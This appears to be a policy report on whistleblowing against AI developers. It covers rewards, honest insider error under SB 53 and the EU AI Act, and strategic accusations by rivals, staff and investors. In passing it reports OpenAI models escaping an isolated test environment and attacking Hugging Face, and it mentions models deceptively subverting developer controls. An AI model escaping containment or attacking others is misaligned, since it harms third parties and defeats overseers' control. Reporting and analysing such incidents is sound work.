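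In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales got around this problem by comparing industries. They identified who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and insiders can therefore often bring qui tam suits, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

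Health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards, but a threefold difference is large enough to suggest that payment brings in more true reports. We can't tell from this study whether payment also brings in more false ones, because the sample left out accusations that courts had dismissed. A reward that drew ten baseless accusations for every true one would look the same in the study as one that drew only true ones.

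Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos came closer to measuring quality in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021). They compared False Claims Act suits filed under stronger and weaker cash incentives. With stronger incentives, whistleblowers filed more suits. The government investigated the suits for longer and took over a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in a settlement.

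If the extra money had mainly attracted false or overoptimistic claims, the shares of suits that the government took over and that ended in settlement should have fallen. They didn't, which is the best field evidence against the idea that larger rewards lower the quality of reports. However, the government doesn't take over cases on merit alone, and innocent companies sometimes settle. The study also came out before data miners were filing almost half of all qui tam suits.

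A larger reward can also improve the evidence in a report without making the accusation more likely to be true. An insider who hopes to be paid has a reason to collect invoices and emails before filing. Suppose 44 percent of reports are true, and better documents raise the chance of confirming a true one from 50 to 80 percent. The substantiation rate then rises from 22 to 35 percent, although the share of reports that are true is still 44 percent. An agency would welcome the better evidence, because it often can't act on a true tip that lacks it.

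Other researchers have looked at whether rewards deter violations. Nyreröd and Spagnolo review several of these studies:

- In Israel, a reward program for tips about tax evasion had a deterrent effect.
- In the United States, the SEC's reward program deterred companies from aggressive financial reporting.
- In laboratory experiments, rewards made participants less likely to form price-fixing cartels. They also strongly deterred illegal deals between people who interacted only once, but had little effect when the same people dealt with each other repeatedly.

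These results are indirect evidence that rewards produce accurate enforcement, because in the formal models a program that mostly helped liars win would deter very little. But a program could receive thousands of bad tips and still deter violations, as long as its staff threw them out. Nyreröd and Spagnolo conclude that the common worries about rewards have not come true. Both support reward programs, and Spagnolo co-authored one of the cartel experiments.

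A reward can affect what people do without being their main motive. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. At least 87 percent appeared to have acted partly for moral reasons. Money played a role in 27 percent of cases, even though rewards were rarely available. Beri and Baker also cite a 2010 study of people who had brought qui tam suits against drug companies. These whistleblowers stood to receive a share of the recovery, but the motives they mentioned most were integrity, justice and altruism.

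People have reason to describe their own motives favorably, so Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case. They acknowledge that their sample contains only successful whistleblowers, so it can't show how often people with any particular motive are wrong. At least 90 percent of the 30 whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. That knowledge may be why they succeeded, and it would be unwise to expect it of everyone who writes to an AI hotline.

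### Protection can attract false reports too

An insider can gain from a false report even if nobody pays for it. Suppose an engineer at an AI company expects to lose her job for poor work. If she reports a safety violation first, the company may hesitate to dismiss her, because that would look like retaliation. Legal protection is then worth at least a few months' salary to her, whether or not the violation happened.

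*Whistleblower Protection: Theory and Experimental Evidence* (2020), by Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider, reports a laboratory experiment comparing two rules for protecting whistleblowers. One rule based protection on what the employee claimed to believe, and the other, stricter rule based it on the facts. The belief-based rule produced more true reports and more false ones. The false reports made prosecutors less willing to investigate, which weakened deterrence. The stricter rule reduced these problems.

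The experiment suggests that some people may have a material reason to lie even when a channel offers no rewards. But the students risked only a few euros, while an engineer who lies to an Attorney General risks her reputation and possibly prosecution. California's SB 53 also requires reasonable grounds for most reports, not just a claim to believe them. So the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

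Protecting insiders only when their reports prove true would also silence some honest ones. A researcher who is 70 percent sure that her company hid a test result would, by her own estimate, have a 30 percent chance of losing her protection if she reported it.

### The British debate

In a 2014 note to a parliamentary committee, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority advised against paying whistleblowers. They argued that rewards would be ineffective and that there was no empirical evidence that rewards increased the "number or quality of disclosures" to regulators. They also raised the concern that rewards would attract malicious reports.

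Buccirossi and colleagues call this criticism "apparently unsubstantiated" and list research that was already available in 2014. The list includes the comparison of health care with other industries, Engstrom's studies of qui tam suits, and laboratory experiments in which rewards encouraged reporting and deterred wrongdoing. It also includes a study that found most companies opposing the SEC's reward program had dubious corporate governance.

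The industry comparison is a good answer to the claim that rewards don't work. The study of corporate opponents is a weaker one, because a badly run company can still be right that a program will attract false accusations. None of this research measured what share of the tips sent to a regulator were true, so the British authorities had reason to doubt that rewards improve the quality of tips, but this doesn't show that rewards make tips worse.

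When the United States considered rewarding tips about price-fixing around 2011, its competition enforcers worried that rewards would generate meritless claims and make whistleblowers less credible as witnesses, according to Nyreröd and Spagnolo. They propose paying the first person who reports a cartel and having a second, unpaid participant testify in exchange for leniency. That could work for a cartel, which involves several companies, but it would be less useful if only one researcher at an AI company knew that a safety test had been skipped.

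Britain has since moved towards paying informants. In 2023 its competition authority raised its maximum reward for information about cartels from £100,000 to £250,000. In 2024 Nick Ephgrave, then head of the Serious Fraud Office, called for paying whistleblowers. In November 2025 the tax authority introduced a scheme, modelled on American ones, that offers informants 15 to 30 percent of the extra tax collected in large cases.

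The new tax scheme could help settle the argument if the authority published how many tips it received, investigated and confirmed before and after the change. Large tax cases take years, so the totals paid out will be little use as evidence for some time.

### More tips, more true tips or a worse mix?

The evidence that rewards bring in more true reports is fairly strong, at least for fraud against the government. No good field evidence shows that rewards lower the share of reports that are true, and the best study of False Claims Act suits suggests the opposite. But the people in that study had to find a lawyer and file a complaint in court, whereas anyone can fill in the SEC's online form. Two people have sent the SEC some 33,000 tips in three years. A reward could easily raise the share of true reports among lawsuits while lowering it among online tips.

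Rewards can be worth offering even if they lower the share of tips that are true. Suppose an AI regulator receives 100 tips a year without rewards, 30 of them true, and 300 with rewards, 60 of them true. The share of true tips falls from 30 to 20 percent. If the regulator can investigate all 300, it finds 60 violations instead of 30. If it can investigate only 100 and has to pick them at random, it finds about 20, compared with 30 without rewards.

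## How could an honest insider be wrong about an AI training violation?

An honest insider who reports a training violation has usually seen something happen, such as a huge job running on the company's chips or a safety test being removed from the schedule. If she is wrong, the mistake tends to come when she works out what the law required, because that may depend on a fact that another team holds or a decision that nobody told her about.

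### What one employee can see

AI developers divide the work of training among many teams. One allocates chips, another runs the main training job, and others fine-tune the model (train it further for particular uses), test it or write the public safety report. Suppose a tester learns that managers cancelled her biological-weapons test a week before a release. She reports that the company released the model untested, unaware that an outside contractor had run a stricter version of the same test. Managers did cancel her test, but the company didn't commit the violation she reported.

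Some exceptions that an insider may not know about are in the rules themselves. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff from the evaluation group METR, mentions several. For example, SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, but the developer can choose another reasonable schedule by writing to the office. A researcher who sees a quarter pass without a summary can't tell whether the developer missed a deadline or chose a different schedule in a letter she hasn't seen.

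The EU has a similar exception. Most large developers have signed its Code of Practice, which explains how to comply with the AI Act. Signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate each new model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". An engineer who notices that no outsiders evaluated a model may not know that a colleague had classified it that way. A company that never signed the code, such as Meta, may be able to skip one of the code's steps without breaking the law, because it can comply by other means.

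Deadlines also differ between laws. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. An employee who has read about the New York law might report a Californian company as late on the fourth day, when it still has eleven days left. The deadline also runs from when the company discovers the incident, which can be long after it happened.

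It can even be unclear whether an incident is reportable. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI employee could easily have assumed that the company had to report this to California. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it didn't have to, because the duty covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

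Kodama and Chen's wider list of reportable incidents includes a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls, except in an evaluation designed to elicit deception. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking, so an employee would have had some grounds to think the exception didn't apply, even if a court eventually disagreed.

### Counting the operations

SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations looks easier to apply, since it is only a number. Suppose an engineer sees 20,000 chips running for 100 days. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, and she assumes that it achieves 40 percent of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is:

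*20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations*

That is below the threshold. Then a colleague mentions that the team trains at lower precision, storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16. The same chip can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations in the same time. If it still achieves 40 percent of its peak, the total is about 1.4 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold. SB 53 does not adjust for precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. But if the colleague was talking about a different run, the engineer's total is twice what it should be, even though her arithmetic is correct.

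She could make the same error by copying the wrong line from the chip's data sheet, because manufacturers often advertise a doubled peak speed that applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros. Her result also depends on her guess of 40 percent. The run would cross the threshold if the chips achieved 58 percent of the 16-bit peak, or if it continued at 40 percent until day 145.

Insiders can also err in the other direction and miss a violation. For example, an engineer who assumes a run uses 16-bit training when it really uses 8-bit will conclude there is nothing to report.

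The total also depends on what counts as one model. SB 53 counts the computing operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which brings it under the Act's strictest rules, once its cumulative training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

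| What happened | Operations per model | SB 53 threshold (10²⁶) | EU threshold (10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit run | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | Below | Above |
| The same run in 8-bit | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |
| One 16-bit run, then 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |
| Two 16-bit runs that produce separate models | 6.9 × 10²⁵ each | Both below | Both above |
| A second 16-bit run that continues training the first model | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |

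The engineer's doubts about number formats make no difference in Europe, because a run of this size is far above the EU threshold on any assumption. They would matter for a run a tenth as large. With 2,000 chips, the total would be 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations, and fine-tuning with another 3.5 × 10²⁴ would put the model above the threshold.

The two laws also describe the computing total differently. The AI Act's preamble includes computing used to generate synthetic training data, which SB 53's definition doesn't mention. The same model could therefore have a larger total under the AI Act than under SB 53.

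The last two rows of the table would look identical on a dashboard that shows only chips and dates. The engineer could tell them apart only by knowing whether the second run started from the first model's weights. Failed runs raise a similar problem. If a run crashes and the team restarts it from a saved copy, the work before that copy belongs to the same model. If the team discards the weights and starts over, the first attempt probably doesn't count, since nothing from it went into the finished model.

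A correct total above the threshold means only that SB 53 covers the developer. The developer violates the law if it then fails to do what the law requires, such as publishing a safety report. The law also covers a developer that has only begun training such a model, so the planned length of the run matters from the first day. The engineer may have no way to find out how long that is.

### When the rule is the company's own promise

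SB 53 leaves much of its safety standard to large developers, which must each publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. Many of these frameworks make vague promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every developer it assessed a score below 25 percent for defining how much risk is tolerable, and criticised thresholds that rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A tester and her manager can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the company followed its framework.

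OpenAI has already faced a public accusation of this kind. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. This was the first model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for classifying dangerous capabilities. Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The group argued that a High rating triggered special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

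OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that a High rating was enough to require the safeguards. It also acknowledged that the company had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect measures.

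The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

The system card contains evidence for both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in one outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations. But a US government testing centre found it still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that the model's results in simulated networks suggested improved long-horizon autonomy.

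An OpenAI tester who had watched those long runs and read the framework literally could have sent the Attorney General a careful and sincere tip. She might not have known that the company's Safety Advisory Group had considered the question and concluded the opposite. Whether she was mistaken would depend on the meaning of an ambiguous passage in the framework and on an ability that OpenAI couldn't measure directly.

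The second accusation concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to serve as its framework under SB 53. It set out three risk tiers in each of several categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported in September that the safety reports for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers, and that the Midas Project alleged at least three violations during the year. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied.

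Anyone can read the reports and confirm that the tiers are missing, but it is harder to establish that OpenAI had to include them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. OpenAI may also have assigned tiers internally without publishing them. An insider who had seen the internal assessment could tell whether it had, but the Midas Project could not because it was working from public documents.

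Neither accusation has led to a publicly known finding or penalty. In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The state did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the claims rest on unfair competition and public nuisance law. One allegation is that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, but we can't tell from the suit how the Attorney General reads the two passages that the Midas Project relied on.

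### Which records would settle the question

An allegation can take anywhere from minutes to months to check, depending mainly on who holds the evidence. The times in this table are rough guesses that assume competent agency staff and a cooperative company.

| Allegation | Time to check | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The company has published no safety framework | Minutes | Its website and archived copies of it |
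| It reported an incident late | Days | The internal record of when staff discovered the incident, and the state's record of when the report arrived |
| It trained a model above the threshold without declaring it | Weeks | Job logs, chip allocation records, and a record of which weights each run started from |
| It ran a safety test and withheld the result | Weeks or months | The complete evaluation results, the published report, and messages about what to leave out |
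| It understated a risk | Months | Evaluation results, drafts of the report, and internal messages between the people who wrote it |

In the computing example, an investigator would need more than one kind of record. Chip allocation records show which team had the 20,000 chips, but not whether the chips were idle for part of the time. Job logs show which programs ran on them and for how long, and the settings saved with each job should show the number format. With these records, the investigator would replace the engineer's two guesses, the number format and the 40 percent, with recorded values.

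An allegation that a company withheld a test result takes longer to investigate because there may be a good reason to leave the result out, such as a faulty test or a model that had seen the answers during training. The full evaluation results would show whether staff repeated the test and what they found. If they didn't repeat it, investigators would have to read internal messages to learn why staff left the result out. A message that reads "let's leave this one out" could come from a manager hiding a danger or from a scientist discarding a broken test.

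An allegation of understated risk takes even longer to investigate, because two competent people can draw different conclusions from the same results. Investigators would look for signs that the authors didn't believe what they published, such as an early draft that gave a much higher estimate, with no new evidence to explain the change.

These times would be longer if the company resisted. The state served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). About six weeks later, the state alleged in the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI had handed over little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted correspondence.

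An insider can shorten an agency's search by naming the record that would prove her wrong. If she reports only that "the company trained an undeclared frontier model," the agency could demand a year of logs. It can ask for one file if she gives the training job's name and dates and says she is unsure of the number format.

### What a "reasonable belief" standard does with honest error

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, explains that a whistleblower meets the reasonable-belief test if a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed the same thing in equivalent circumstances.

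The same mistake is therefore easier to excuse in some people than in others. A data-centre technician who can see only chips and dates might reasonably accept a colleague's word that a run used 8-bit numbers. A court might find the same belief unreasonable in the engineer who configured the run, because she could have opened the settings file. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an employee who had read the framework literally would have had a good defence against a charge of carelessness, since OpenAI conceded that the wording could give that impression.

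The standard therefore gives insiders a reason to check what they can easily check. But the missing facts are often in files they aren't allowed to open, and an employee who goes looking for them could give the company a separate, lawful reason to dismiss her.

### Advice before reporting

An insider could discover some of these mistakes before reporting if she had someone to ask. Kodama and Chen recommend consulting a lawyer before reporting internally or externally, and note that many whistleblower lawyers offer free consultations. A lawyer can tell her which deadline applies and whether the law protects her, but few lawyers could say whether 40 percent is a sensible figure for chip use.

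The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that Koch runs, offers a service called Third Opinion for technical questions. An insider can anonymously put questions to independent experts, whom she and the Initiative choose together, without revealing confidential information. Withholding that information matters because the federal trade-secret immunity covers confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers, but normally not to outside engineers.

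An expert could therefore tell her that 8-bit operations count in full under SB 53, or that her figure for peak speed looks twice as high as it should be, but not which format her company used. Experts consulted in this way are better at catching errors of law and method than missing facts.

Suppose that 100 insiders suspect a violation and 40 of them are right. Without advice, all 100 report. With advice, 40 of the 60 who are wrong decide not to report, but so do 4 of the 40 who are right. The agency then receives 56 tips, of which 36 are true, so advice raises the share of true tips from 40 to 64 percent. If the agency has time to investigate only 50 tips and picks them at random, it will find about 32 violations instead of 20. But if it has time to investigate all 100, advice will reduce the number of violations it finds from 40 to 36.

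Advice therefore helps an overloaded agency most, and it could leave an agency with time to spare worse off. The insider has her own reason to want advice in either case, because she may be about to risk her career over a data sheet she misread.

The people best placed to correct her usually work for the company. Someone in its compliance team could show her the letter that changed the reporting schedule, and under SB 53 she can raise the matter anonymously through the internal channel if her job involves managing catastrophic risk. But if the violation is real, asking may warn the people responsible for it. A regulator could run an advice line instead. LawAI argues that an official reporting channel would ease companies' worries about trade secrets. The same reasoning supports an official advice line, because its staff could look at a confidential job log that an independent expert shouldn't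 see. Some insiders would hesitate to call, fearing that a question would start an investigation before they had decided to report.

Advice also takes time, which an insider doesn't always have. If she thinks her company will release a dangerous model on Friday, advice that arrives the following week is of little use. It may be better to report at once and say plainly which facts she hasn't been able to check.

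## How could rivals and aggrieved staff use accusations against AI developers?

Rivals and aggrieved staff can gain from an accusation even if it fails, unlike people who report a company only for the reward. A competitor may want to delay a rival's launch by a month, or an employee may want her dismissal to look like retaliation, and either can succeed before an agency decides whether the report was true. Heavier penalties for lying won't deter most of them, because their reports are often accurate or at least arguable.

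### Drug petitions that usually lose

The best measurements of this behaviour come from the US drug industry. Anyone can file a "citizen petition" with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to raise a concern about a medicine's safety or effectiveness. Makers of brand-name drugs often file them against generics, the cheaper copies that need FDA approval before sale.

Most of these petitions fail. The law professor Michael Carrier and his co-author Daryl Wander found 161 petitions from 2001 to 2010 that the FDA had clearly granted or denied. The FDA had denied 130 of them, or 81 percent, according to FDA Law Blog's *New Study Examines Citizen Petitions* (2012). Carrier's *Five Actions To Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* (2018) reports that the FDA denied 92 percent of petitions against pending generics from 2011 to 2015.

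As with whistleblower rewards, a denial doesn't mean that the accusation was false. The 81 percent denial rate leaves out 16 mixed decisions and 81 petitions for which the researchers found no response. With those included, the FDA had denied only about half of the petitions. Feldman, Gray and Ashkenazi report in *Empirical Evidence of Drug Companies Using Citizen Petitions to Hold Off Competition* that some companies also ask the FDA to impose a requirement on one generic drug that it already imposes on all generics. The FDA can deny such a petition even if every statement in it is correct.

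A company may profit from filing a petition against a generic drug even if the FDA rejects it. The FDA has five months to answer, and a delay of that length can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the maker of a best-selling drug. If the delay is worth $300 million, or about $2 million a day, a petition that costs $500,000 to prepare pays for itself if it delays the generic by six hours on average.

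The timing of the petitions suggests that many companies think this way. Of 158 petitions that Feldman and colleagues could match to an approved generic, 33 (21 percent) arrived in the last six months before approval. The FDA takes about four years to approve a generic, so if companies filed at random times, only about 13 percent of petitions would arrive that late.

Congress tried to stop the abuse of FDA petitions in 2007. It gave the FDA a deadline for answering them, and it required petitioners to name their funders and certify that they had included unfavourable information and had not deliberately delayed filing. The share of petitions filed in the 18 months before approval then rose from 41 to 56 percent. There is no sign that companies stopped filing late, though the deadline may explain some of the rise, because approval can come sooner after a petition if the FDA answers it sooner.

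The FDA reports very little delay. In a correction in its *Annual CDER Reports to Congress*, it says such petitions delayed no approvals in fiscal 2017. The 28-day delay it first listed for that year belonged to the year before. Feldman and colleagues also count a less visible burden, the staff time the FDA spends on petitions instead of on the generics. Even rare delays can make petitions worthwhile, because at $2 million a day, 28 days would pay for 112 petitions.

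The 2007 law also lets the FDA reject a petition summarily, but only if the company filed it mainly to cause delay and it raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face. So a company that files mainly to cause delay still gets a full answer if its argument is plausible.

AI developers are less exposed to this tactic for now, because SB 53 lets them release a model without anyone's approval, while a generic drug can't be sold until the FDA approves it. A rival's tip could still delay a launch if the developer's lawyers wanted to investigate it first, but nothing obliges the developer to wait. If lawmakers required licences for frontier models, a complaint in the last weeks before a licensing decision could become as valuable to a rival as a late drug petition.

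### When a complaint is a sham

US antitrust law gives a developer a poor basis for suing a rival over groundless complaints to regulators, because courts usually protect companies that ask the government to act against their competitors.

The rule goes back to *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). A group of railroads had run a deceptive publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking companies, and the Supreme Court held that this didn't violate antitrust law. The Court reasoned that antitrust law regulates business and not politics, and that a government needs to hear what people want from it, even when their motives are selfish. The First Amendment also protects the right to petition the government, and Carrier traces the FDA's petition process to that right.

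Companies are generally immune from antitrust liability for petitioning the government, but sham petitions are an exception. In *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), the Supreme Court set out a two-part test for sham lawsuits, which lower courts have also applied to complaints to agencies. First, the complaint must be objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable person could expect it to succeed. The court considers motive only if the complaint meets that standard, and then asks whether the company was trying to hurt its competitor through the process rather than the result.

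A petition with an 8 percent chance of success could easily pass the first part. When a company files a series of complaints, some appeals courts look at the pattern instead, which makes it easier to show that the company didn't care whether it won.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much room this leaves for strategic complaints. OpenAI admitted that the wording of its framework was ambiguous, so a court would almost certainly not have called the same complaint a sham, even if a rival laboratory had sent it to the Attorney General purely to spoil the launch. The rival would lose its protection if it invented a test result, and lying to a federal agency is a crime in any case.

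### Rivals in court

A rival who wants to see a developer's secrets has little to gain from a tip, because the agency doesn't share its findings with the sender. A lawsuit is more useful, since each side can demand documents from the other. Courts often let only outside lawyers see the most sensitive documents, but the rival may still learn something from the case.

Competitors sometimes become relators under the False Claims Act. Island Industries, which makes pipe fittings, accused a competitor, Sigma, of making false statements to customs to avoid import duties. A jury agreed, and in 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the verdict. A competitor has a motive to bring such a suit, but it also knows the trade well enough to notice when a price is impossibly low. Similarly, an AI company would be better able than most outsiders to judge whether a rival could have trained a given model with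 the computing power it declared.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows what a rival can gain from a case that fails. Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years and now runs a competing AI company. He accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Altman's deputy of turning to moneymaking behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that he asked the court to award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure.

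The jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026. By then OpenAI had been through a three-week public trial as it headed for a stock market listing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) concluded that the trial had hurt both sides. The verdict concerned a deadline, so it doesn't settle whether Musk's accusation was true. His motive is also unclear, because he was both a competitor and a donor who felt cheated.

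Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had made its own accusation in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, urged them to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). The letter was a tip from one rival about another, sent shortly before a trial between them. An official who dismissed all such tips would ignore this one even if Kwon's facts were right.

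### Staff who move between rivals

Few companies train frontier models, and researchers often move between them. Suppose the tester from the earlier example joins a competitor and tells its lawyers about the safety test that her old managers cancelled. The lawyers send the Attorney General a tip. The tip is based on inside knowledge, but the competitor would gain from a scandal, and nobody there can find out whether a contractor ran a stricter test after she left.

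She would also be worse off than if she had reported the matter herself. If she gave documents to a competitor's lawyers, her old employer could argue that the federal trade-secret immunity didn't cover her because she had a purpose besides reporting.

Changing employers also leaves people with shares in companies they no longer work for. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there, warning that AI could kill everyone. He gave up his Anthropic equity, which would have vested two months later, but still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. His warning was about everyone who builds such systems, and an attack by OpenAI's own agents had contributed to his decision to leave, so he probably wasn't trying to drive customers from Anthropic to OpenAI, even though that could have benefited him financially.

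### Employees who report before they lose their jobs

An employee who reports a violation just before her employer dismisses her can benefit even if the agency drops her tip within a week, because her protection depends on whether she had reasonable grounds for the report, not on its outcome.

Suppose managers agree on a Monday to dismiss an engineer for poor work. On Wednesday she tells the Attorney General that the company's incident notice was late, and on Friday they dismiss her. If she claims retaliation, the company may have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. An email from Monday recording the decision would help a great deal. Without a written record, a company may prefer to keep her on or pay her to leave instead of dismissing her.

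The same three days could also fit a real case of retaliation, in which managers decided on Thursday to dismiss the employee and then claimed to have decided on Monday. In Beri and Baker's 30 cases, at least 77 percent of the whistleblowers first reported while still in the job, and between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation. Honest whistleblowers are often dismissed soon after they report, so timing alone can't distinguish them from manipulative ones.

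### Leverage in a settlement

A departing employee who wants money has the most leverage before she reports anything. Once the Attorney General has a tip, she can't take it back, so the company has less reason to pay for her silence. That is why the manager in the earlier example mentioned one lapse to the authorities and only hinted at the others.

After reporting, an employee can still seek money from the company by offering to settle her own retaliation claim. Suppose defending the claim would cost the company $800,000 and force three senior researchers to testify about how they train models. The company might pay $500,000 to settle, even if it was confident of winning and the agency had already closed the tip.

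Demanding money in return for not reporting a crime can amount to extortion, and California's professional rules forbid lawyers to threaten administrative charges to gain an advantage in a civil dispute. But a lawyer can describe a client's concerns in a letter without making a threat, and the company will understand that a report could follow.

Settlements can also hide true reports. If a company pays an accuser not to mention real lapses, the agency loses information it needed, and both parties have reason to keep the deal quiet.

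### Investors who bet on a fall

A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. If an investor sells $50 million of borrowed shares in an AI company and the price falls by 11 percent, the profit is $5.5 million before costs. The investor earns this in days and can also try for an SEC reward, which takes years and depends on a successful case.

The SEC keeps tips confidential, so a tip alone won't move the share price. The investor also has to publish the accusation, and the tip mainly helps it look serious. The investor can truthfully write "we have sent our findings to the SEC" even if nobody there ever reads them.

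Harry Markopolos warned the SEC for years that Bernard Madoff was running a fraud, and he was right. His case is the only one of Beri and Baker's in which money may have been the sole motive. In 2019 he accused General Electric of a $38 billion accounting fraud while working with a hedge fund that had bet against its shares, which fell 11 percent that day. The company called his accusation market manipulation. The SEC later fined General Electric $200 million for misleading investors, partly about the insurance business that Markopolos had criticised, but it did not find a fraud on the scale he had described.

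Companies are most sensitive to accusations when they are about to sell shares to the public. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that after Coxon's resignation, David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic's planned offering must be paused until someone could investigate the whistleblower's claims. Anthropic then expected to start marketing the shares in mid-October at the earliest.

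It is hard to see what an investigator would have looked for. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what competition would lead companies to do later. An investor who wanted to disrupt the offering could have quoted Sacks without making any accusation.

### Campaigners

Campaigners who want attention for a cause can get it by filing a formal complaint, whatever the regulator decides. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little, according to Fortune. The group got press coverage and a public reply from OpenAI within days, and a later rejection by the Attorney General would not have undone either.

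Publicity can be a reasonable aim. The Midas Project's complaint relied on public documents, so publishing it let other people check the argument. But campaigners have a reason to choose the most alarming of several possible readings, and to complain about famous companies instead of the ones most likely to be breaking the rules.

Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views by the time he spoke to Mills. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) argued that the resignation was part of an organised media strategy by a group that had long expected AI to be disastrous, but he granted that Coxon's fears seemed sincere. Both may be true, because a sincere person can still plan his publicity carefully.

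### What grudges tell an investigator

Beri and Baker found signs of a grudge in 10 of their 30 cases (33 percent). The evidence was unclear in nine others, so the true share could be as high as 63 percent. At least six of the ten whistleblowers who showed signs of a grudge also had a moral motive, since 26 of the 30 did.

These cases show that people with grudges can be right about important things, but a sample of successes can't show how often they are wrong. Suppose 100 people with grudges send reports, 50 of the reports are true, and 10 of the true ones become famous. If another 900 people sent untrue reports, a researcher who studied only the famous cases would see the same 10, although the share of untrue reports would have risen from 50 to 95 percent.

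A grudge can also result from reporting. Half of the whistleblowers in the sample first went to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent eventually went outside it. Someone whose managers ignored her first report, or punished her for it, has good reason to be angry by the time she writes to a regulator. An official who meets her only then may wrongly conclude that anger led her to report in the first place.

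### "Strategic" as an accusation

Companies can gain by accusing their critics in much the same way. If a company describes a whistleblower as a leaker or a rival's agent, journalists may hesitate to publish her story and colleagues may decide not to support her. The company keeps those benefits even if the description later proves wrong. Wirecard claimed that its accusers were manipulating the market, and it took years for that claim to be discredited.

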